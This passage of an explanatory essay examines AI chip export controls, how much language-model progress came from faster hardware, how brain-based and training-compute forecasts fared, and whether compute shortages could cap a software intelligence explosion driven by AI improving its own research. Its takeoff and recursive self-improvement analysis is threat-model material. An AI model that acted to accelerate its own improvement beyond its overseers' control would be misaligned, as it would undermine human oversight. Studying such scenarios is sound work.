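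Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China. These chips were as fast at arithmetic as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia cut their links to 400 billion bytes per second, which put them outside the rule. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers designed the training around the slower links.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the threshold for links, so a high speed score alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also introduced performance density, the speed score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a Chinese company could have bought many small chips, each below the speed limit, and combined them.

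Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's peak speed but more memory bandwidth, at 4 trillion bytes per second against 3.35 trillion. The speed limits did not stop its sale, and it suited generating text with a language model, where memory is usually the limit.

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of separate high-bandwidth memory stacks that deliver more than 2 billion bytes per second per square millimetre, because Chinese chipmakers needed them for their own AI chips. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government again said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It began to allow H20 sales a few months later.

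Under a January 2026 rule, BIS agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with both a speed score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 trillion bytes per second. It had previously presumed it would refuse such licences. The H200, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second, is within both limits. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000 and 8 trillion, exceeds both.

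The January limits still treat the H100 and the H200 alike, although on Epoch AI's index an H200 is equivalent to about three H100s for agents with long histories. Neither limit covers memory capacity, which accounts for much of that difference. A chipmaker could therefore add memory to a permitted chip and make it considerably better at running agents without bringing it closer to either limit.

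## How much of AI's progress came from faster chips, and how have hardware forecasts fared?

Training runs have grown much faster than chips have sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four- to sixfold). Chip speed has grown only about 1.35-fold a year in a fixed number format, or 1.6-fold if gains from switching to smaller formats are included. Developers supplied the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer.

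### Splitting up the growth of training runs

These factors multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is to count doublings. A fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, and a chip that gets 1.35 times as fast supplies 0.43 of them. The share that came from chip speed is therefore:

ln 1.35 ÷ ln 5 = 0.30 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 19%

Over five years at these rates, training runs grow about 3,100-fold and chips become 4.5 times as fast. If chips had not become faster, developers would have needed 4.5 times as many of them for the same run, and correspondingly more money and electricity. At the recent pace, training runs grow 4.5-fold in 11 months, so five years of faster chips equaled about one year of growth in training runs.

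Epoch AI has also measured the three causes directly, using the ten largest models at each date since 2018.

| Cause | Growth per year | Range | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

Chips get a larger share here mainly because the three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2-fold for the same period. Epoch AI attributes the difference to not having all three figures for every model.

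Smaller number formats raise the share due to faster chips only a little, because developers had largely switched from 32 to 16 bits before this period. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in chip speed rises from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year if its analysis starts in 2017 instead of 2018, probably because Nvidia introduced its first circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic in 2017. Some developers have since moved to 8 bits, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3. One extra doubling of speed, spread over five years, would raise yearly growth from 1.35 to about 1.55 times and the share due to chips from 19% to 27%. With the figure of 1.6 for all formats, the share would be 29%.

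In the 22 models for which Epoch AI has estimates, the share of peak speed that chips reached rose by about 10% a year, although the sample is small and the true growth rate could be zero. The share would have fallen if slow memory and links had been reducing the gains from faster chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year. Anthropic's is growing fourfold, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, cheaper computing accounts for 16 to 19% of the growth in what these companies can buy, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

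These shares won't last, because developers seldom let runs go beyond six months. Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 unless developers buy chips even faster. Without longer runs, growth from the other two causes in the table would slow to 2.4-fold a year, and the share from faster chips would rise to 40%.

### Adding better software

AI models improve through better algorithms and data as well as more training computing. Better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and researchers measure software progress by how fast that requirement falls. If it falls to a third in a year, they say that the "effective" computing of a training run of the same size has tripled.

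The most widely quoted rate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to reach a set performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold a year in 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated threefold by taking the fall in the price of running open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* estimate concerns the cost of using a model, while Epoch AI's concerns the computing needed to train one.

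More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay, gives a best guess of tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the computing needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. That pace should be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can learn from the leaders and even train on their models' output.

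The table shows how the share of chip speed in total progress changes with the estimate, if training computing grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain from software | Share from chip speed, fixed format | Share from chip speed, all formats |
|---|---|---|
| None (training computing only) | 19% | 29% |
| 3× | 11% | 17% |
| 10× | 8% | 12% |
| 60× | 5% | 8% |

The fixed-format column is the better guide to Moore's law, because chips speed up by a factor of 1.35 a year when the format stays the same, which is close to Moore's rate of 1.41. On the threefold estimate, Moore's law therefore explains about a tenth of recent progress in language models and about a fifth of the growth in training runs.

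The software figures are uncertain, though, because few companies publish how much computing their models used, and benchmarks stop being useful before they can show a long trend. According to the Epoch AI essay, a critic, Parker Whitfill, found a flaw that could make its author's earlier estimate as much as nine times too fast. A simple check still supports a gain of two- to fivefold a year, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much computing in training as GPT-3 but did far better on a test of general knowledge.

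It is also hard to believe that algorithms alone improved tenfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so its design would have to be about a million times as efficient, and the two designs do not look that different. Much of the gain probably came from better data. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model trained on the output of the larger BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training computation.

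Some software gains also depend on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper that the Epoch AI essay discusses, trained the older LSTM design and the newer transformer at several sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curve to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude and could easily be wrong. If it is roughly right, a good part of the gains attributed to software in the table would never have appeared on the computers of 2012. The percentages divide up the growth correctly, but they understate how much of it depended on faster and cheaper chips.

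### Does computing predict ability?

For a single kind of model trained in a single way, it does so very well. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as training computing *C* grows:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Training a language model with ten times the computing cuts its loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by about 11%. This pattern held over many orders of magnitude. Such scaling laws give developers good reason to expect a bigger training run to produce a better model, but nobody has a formula for predicting from the loss how well a model can debug a program or run an experiment.

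Comparisons across models are messier. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on two benchmarks rise with training compute, but that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same amount. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

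Since late 2024, the best score on the index has risen faster, but the growth of training runs hasn't sped up to match. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose 6 points a year among ordinary models and has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Grok 4 scored 147, about level with a model that OpenAI had released three months earlier, and by July 2026 the best models scored 162. Developers may have done larger runs in secret, but there is no sign of a jump big enough to explain the faster gains.

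DeepSeek's models are a clearer example. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024. Less than a month later, the company released DeepSeek-R1, made by training the same base model further with reinforcement learning, and it scored almost 140. The gain equaled more than a year's progress at the old rate and took a small fraction of the computing used to train the base model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the company described as its largest model, scored 138 the following month, below the much smaller o3-mini.

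Rules that use computing as a proxy for ability have the same problem. When European officials drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99% of all training computing, and the amount it used was a fair guide to ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how reinforcement learning, synthetic data and training on other models' output have weakened the link between computing and ability. Missing data makes it hard to measure by how much. A comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* suggests that the best open models need about a tenth of the computing of the best closed ones, but a reply points out that developers have published figures for too few closed models to tell.

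### Doubling times for chips and for tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, and reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

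| Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Speed per dollar | 30 months |
| Speed of one chip, fixed format | 28 months |
| Speed of one chip, all formats | 18 months |
| AI computing capacity sold each quarter | 9 months |
| Largest training runs, at fivefold a year | 5 months |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 7 months |
| Time horizon, November 2026 | 3.6 months |

The time horizon now doubles almost eight times in the time a chip takes to double in speed at a fixed format. Until about 2024, time horizons and training runs both grew threefold to fivefold a year, so a forecaster could reasonably have used one as a proxy for the other. *METR Time Horizons* reported early in 2026 that horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of computing budgets and could no longer expand so easily.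 The slowdown had not arrived by November, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year.

The Epoch index gives a similar rate. At its launch, five points matched about one doubling of the time horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months. But the two measures share many of the same strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found that progress had sped up on three. Those three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

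The doubling time is fairly secure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

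### What chess implies for the feedback loop

In computer chess, exponential growth in computing produced only a straight line in ratings. Ed Felten, the computer scientist who used the example in Princeton CITP's post, drew a conclusion about takeoff from it. Suppose that designing better machines is like chess, so that a machine's progress as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence *I*:

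dI/dt ∝ log I

Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth and not an explosion. Felten thought this plausible and put the burden of proof on those who expect one.

His assumption amounts to an *r* of about 0.5, compared with about 5 for chip research and around 1 for software. Chess is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to improve a computer, though it may be a better guide to how users experience the improvement. *The Curve of Capability*, an older essay, argues that each doubling of computing produces roughly the same gain in ability, in chess and in most other things, which makes a runaway AI unlikely.

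The essay's own account of Go complicates the rule. In the 1990s the strongest Go programs relied on knowledge that people had written in by hand, and some of them played no better on a faster processor. After programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which picks a move by playing out huge numbers of possible games, each doubling of computing raised a program's rating. Transformers may have similarly allowed language programs to benefit from faster chips. A forecaster who plotted Go ratings against processor speed in 1995 would have seen no relationship, and might have wrongly concluded that hardware didn't matter.

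### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

The classic hardware forecast estimates how many operations a brain does per second, then extends the trend in computer speeds to find when computers will reach that number. Moravec, who later wrote the singularity equations, did this in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and again in the article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998).

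His estimate began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. By 1998 he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its equivalent at 100 trillion instructions per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 20,000 trillion calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he settled on 10,000 trillion.

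| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion | Supercomputer | about 2010 | early 2000s |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | Cheap machine | 2020s | 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20,000 trillion | $1,000 computer | 2019 | about 190× short |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10,000 trillion | Supercomputer | about 2010 | 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10,000 trillion | Personal computer | about 2020 | about 95× short |

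The outcomes for cheap machines are based on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1999 dollars. It does about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. If speed per dollar doubles every 2.1 to 2.5 years, in line with Epoch AI's rates, a card at that price would reach Kurzweil's 1999 figure in the early 2040s. The card is faster with smaller number formats, but still falls short of that figure.

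Moravec's hardware forecasts were excellent. Kurzweil's were good for supercomputers but too optimistic about price. Both men's forecasts of AI were less accurate. Moravec expected the 2010 machine to be enough for human-level intelligence, but in 2010 no computer could hold a sensible conversation. A $2,000 graphics card can now run a small language model, but it does not have a mind like a person's.

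Both men estimated the operations needed to run a mind and paid little attention to those needed to train one. Modern AI models need surprisingly few operations to run. Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, does about 64 billion operations on its weights for each token, so one copy writing 35 tokens per second needs about 2 trillion operations per second, a fiftieth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. But a machine as fast as that estimate would take about 160,000 years to do Grok 4's training run.

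Kurzweil's date for the software may still hold up. In both books he expected a computer to pass for a person in conversation by 2029. In 2025 Jones and Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a human picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a public bet on a much stricter version, with interviews lasting hours, and on the evidence of late 2026 he has a good chance of winning it. If he does, the cheap computers on which he based the forecast will have had little to do with it, because they failed to arrive and companies made up for them by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run.

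### Forecasts from training computing

In a 2020 report usually known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of the time. She defined this as an AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest estimate was the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and her highest was all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Four other estimates fell in between. She then extended the trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms to see when a developer could afford each amount, and weighted the results to get a median date of about 2050.

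Cotra assumed that computing speed per dollar would double every two and a half years, which matches Epoch AI's current estimate. Her assumption about algorithms looks much too slow. She expected the computing requirement to halve every two to three years, a four- to eightfold gain between 2020 and 2026. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the gain is about 700-fold. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she now thought that an AI good enough to speed up AI research would be transformative, and that it would need less training than she had supposed.

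Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, but the direction of the error is clear. The error came from software, so a forecaster with perfect knowledge of every chip up to 2026 would have made the same mistake.

The best-known forecast of 2025 was *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It combined a forecast of computing power with METR's time horizons and an assumption that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. It predicted that AI systems would outdo the best human programmers by March 2027 and that superintelligence would follow by the end of that year. The group expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, slightly less than the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI estimates for the year to mid-2026.

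People who have compared the scenario with late 2026 disagree about its forecast of AI's abilities. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario had AI systems completing tasks worth months of human work by now. Using records from inside AI companies, he calculates that AI handles tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI at an 80% success rate, so the scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. Estimates that convert scores on the Epoch index into METR's time horizons were too high by a factor of 33 to 41.

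The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's 27 hours is about nine times as long. METR had estimated that an expert who knows the work might need as little as a tenth of the time its generally skilled testers took, which would explain most of that difference. Real tasks are also vaguer than test questions. Naam is right that benchmark hours are not equivalent to hours of a researcher's work, but OpenAI's agents are also improving quickly on longer tasks.

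On the speed-up of research, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that events are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He relies on METR's investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out extra computing as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up.

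Outsiders can't settle that dispute without the missing evidence. If Imas and Garicano are right, computing still drives progress at the frontier much as it did before 2024, and forecasters should watch budgets. If METR is right, hardware trends have become a worse guide to AI progress just as the forecasts based on them reach their predicted dates.

### Three unknowns and one graph

Yudkowsky thinks that forecasts of this kind fail for a general reason. He argued in 2021 that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Write *C* for the computing, *K* for the knowledge and *N* for the requirement. Human-level AI then arrives at the first date *t* when:

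C(t) ≥ N(K(t))

Moravec had a good graph of *C* but none of *K*, and almost nobody knows anything about *N*. Yudkowsky said that not knowing any one of the three can make the predicted date wrong, however smooth the graph of another is.

He thinks the brain doesn't determine *N* either, because a well-designed mind could manage with far fewer operations. The brain does at most a few hundred steps in a row each second and makes up for this with enormous parallelism, and he estimates that its computing uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows. Kimi K2.6 supports his view to some extent, since it does a great deal of skilled work with a fiftieth of the computing that Moravec allowed.

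The faster effective computing grows, the less an error in *N* shifts a forecast. In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Moravec says that being wrong twice in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. At the pace of Moore's law, 1.41 times a year, effective computing would take 113 years to grow by that factor. At fifteenfold a year, the product of fivefold growth in training runs and threefold in software, it would take between 14 and 15 years. Not knowing *N* therefore matters much less while budgets and algorithms are growing this fast than it did to a forecaster who relied on chips alone.

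That reassurance holds only while the growth continues. Budgets cannot grow several-fold a year forever, and if developers hit a limit before computing reaches *N*, the remaining wait could grow from a few years to decades.

Computing trends have also done better than the main alternative, asking people. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the median date for machines that beat humans at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047, a 13-year shift that came from respondents reacting to the news. Moravec and Kurzweil, by contrast, named their assumptions, so others could later find which ones had failed.

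Forecasters can also extend the trend in AI ability without forecasting hardware. In January 2026 Cotra continued METR's trend, allowing for some acceleration, and forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By November METR was reporting up to 27 hours, though on a new set of tasks.

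## Could a shortage of computing or bandwidth stop a takeoff driven by software?

The quickest of the three feedback loops is the one in which AI systems improve their own software, because it needs no new chips. Most of the current argument about takeoff is therefore about software. Moore's law would not drive a software takeoff, but limited hardware could still slow it, because researchers need computing to test their ideas.

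Tom Davidson presents the dispute as a short exchange in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A sceptic says that nobody knows which ideas work until they run the experiments, so beyond some point extra AI researchers make no difference. A believer replies that research would at least continue at its higher speed. The sceptic answers that research would slow, because the easy ideas run out and each new one takes more experiments than the last.

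### Two inputs and a ceiling

Economists make the sceptic's case precise with a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The number α sets the weight of each input, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. If it is below 1, ρ is negative and a shortage of either input limits progress, however much there is of the other.

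Now hold K fixed and let L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the formula reduces to a ceiling:

maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)·K

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) × K, or 32K. If both inputs start at 1, research also starts at speed 1, and no number of AI researchers can make it more than 32 times as fast.

| Research labour | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.4 |
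|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 100× | 10× | 6.0× | 3.9× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 4.9× |
| 100,000× | 316× | 20× | 5.5× |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 32× | 5.7× |

The last column is close to a case Epoch AI's researchers made. They took an elasticity of 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be from about 2 to 100.

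Even a ceiling of 32 limits the pace of research, and each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find. Suppose that software's returns to research, *r*, are 1, close to the usual estimates, and that doubling research effort doubles its output (λ = 1). Suppose also that AI labour is so abundant from the first day that research runs at its ceiling. Software efficiency then rises by the same amount each year rather than by the same factor. The table compares this with the recent trend, a roughly threefold increase each year, which developers achieved while adding staff and computing.

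| Years | Recent trend, with growing inputs | Fixed chips, ceiling of 5.7× | Fixed chips, ceiling of 32× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 7× | 36× |
| 2 | 9× | 13× | 71× |
| 3 | 27× | 20× | 107× |

With the lower ceiling, three years of unlimited AI labour on fixed chips produce less progress than the ordinary trend would. With the higher ceiling, developers get more than three years of progress in the first year, and then growth slows sharply.

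### What four laboratories chose to buy

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity measures how strongly a laboratory responds to this change by buying more computing per employee. It should buy far more if it can easily use computing in place of people, and very little more if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

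Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. In that case, a fixed supply of chips puts no ceiling on software progress, and an explosion requires only that *r* be above 1.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, which become more expensive as the models grow. When they used the number of such experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could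 then set off an explosion too.

The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Laboratories rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff counts include people who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

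The first estimate is also uncertain, because it drops to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. An elasticity of 0.89 is just low enough to imply a ceiling on the speed-up, but with α at 0.5 that ceiling would be more than 300-fold.

### How many experiments fit

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, show how much computing goes into research before a company trains the model it releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of its released models. The share was 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, according to figures the two Chinese companies disclosed when they went public. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and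 models that the companies never released.

These shares are rough. A single video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and Denain and Wu could only estimate its cost at between $5 million and $51 million. The figures also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other research computing as on its final runs, while Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. An error of the same size every year would not affect their elasticities, but a changing ratio would.

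If useful experiments had to be as large as the final runs, OpenAI's experiment budget would have paid for about nine repeats of that year's final runs, and a million AI researchers would have had to share them. If researchers could learn the same things from experiments a thousandth of the size, the budget would have paid for about 9,000. Cancelling every final run would have freed only about a tenth more money for experiments.

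### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks that the economic estimates exaggerate how much a shortage of computing would slow a takeoff. His strongest point is that the formula holds computing fixed, when the input researchers need is experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research labor and the number of experiments then both grow during the takeoff, so neither holds back its pace.

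The sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them, because they also make frontier models effectively bigger. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over ten years, since training runs grew much faster than the stock of chips. If these experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, where extra staff could not have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a mild shortage, because laboratories were hiring quickly throughout.

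He also argues that the usual estimates come from situations unlike a takeoff. They typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changes about twofold, whereas a takeoff would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. Economists also find that labour replaces equipment more easily over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit the workers and equipment they have. Human firms take years to do that, but fast-thinking AI researchers might need days or weeks.

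One of his examples doesn't help if the stock of chips is fixed. He notes that an unlimited number of AI researchers could in principle replace computing entirely by doing an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. But AI researchers run on chips too, and doing the arithmetic this way would take far more computing than running the experiment.

Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds it hard to believe that unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress less than 30-fold. He says that within this range the value of ρ makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter sooner in the earlier table, where 1,000 times the labour makes research 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if it is −0.2.

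He gives a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training computing within a year on existing hardware. The 36-fold gain in the second table is far smaller. Meeting his definition would require a ρ very close to zero, an *r* well above 1, or experiments whose computing needs fall as fast as he expects.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 avoid estimating ρ for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much a slightly better model speeds up the research behind the next one. Progress on fixed inputs accelerates if the product of three numbers is above 1:

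returns to research × extra research effort per point of ability × points of ability per unit of software progress > 1

They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the returns to research they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. For the last number they use 6.5, the points a model gains when the computing used to train it rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms help as much as extra computing. The remaining number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

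They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any productivity benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

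Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the shortfall larger. The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as one recent Epoch AI estimate suggests, the returns to research double and the threshold falls to about 7%, below Cunningham and colleagues' 9%. If research effort is growing faster than threefold, the threshold rises. They also expect the gain per point to increase, as it did between the early GPT models and the later ones, so a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough.

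Their appendix describes another way for fixed computing to act as a brake. As with the transformer and the LSTM, some algorithms show their full advantage only in large training runs. In an extreme version, ability *C* depends on algorithms *A* and training computing *T* like this:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 multiplies ability by ten, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. An AI system confined to its present chips could invent algorithms that it lacked the computing power to use. The evidence for this kind of bias comes from a period when developers kept enlarging their runs and so had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large ones. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

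METR's work on NanoGPT, a small language model, gives some idea of what extra thinking achieves. METR compared the cost of speeding up the model's training with human labour and with AI agents. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence about agents in general.

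### More tasks or more workers

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable units of labour. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip gets done on those tasks.

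A software explosion needs gains in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers has to cover more tasks, so each gets less attention. Chips are fixed in the model, so only efficiency gains can enlarge the AI workforce.

For each kind of progress Tadepalli calculates a return that must exceed 1, from historical growth rates:

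efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.92 means growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The capability return of 3.45 relies on METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks, which imply that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software.

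The returns range from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, and uncertainty about its growth rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

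The 49% figure leaves out the sceptic's main objection, that experiments also need computing. The model counts only the computing used to run AI researchers, and Tadepalli says this omits potentially one of the largest obstacles. Adding a need for frontier-scale experiments could only lower the figure. He also excludes AI that surpasses people at choosing what to study, except as a gain in efficiency, and including it would raise the figure.

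### Where bandwidth enters

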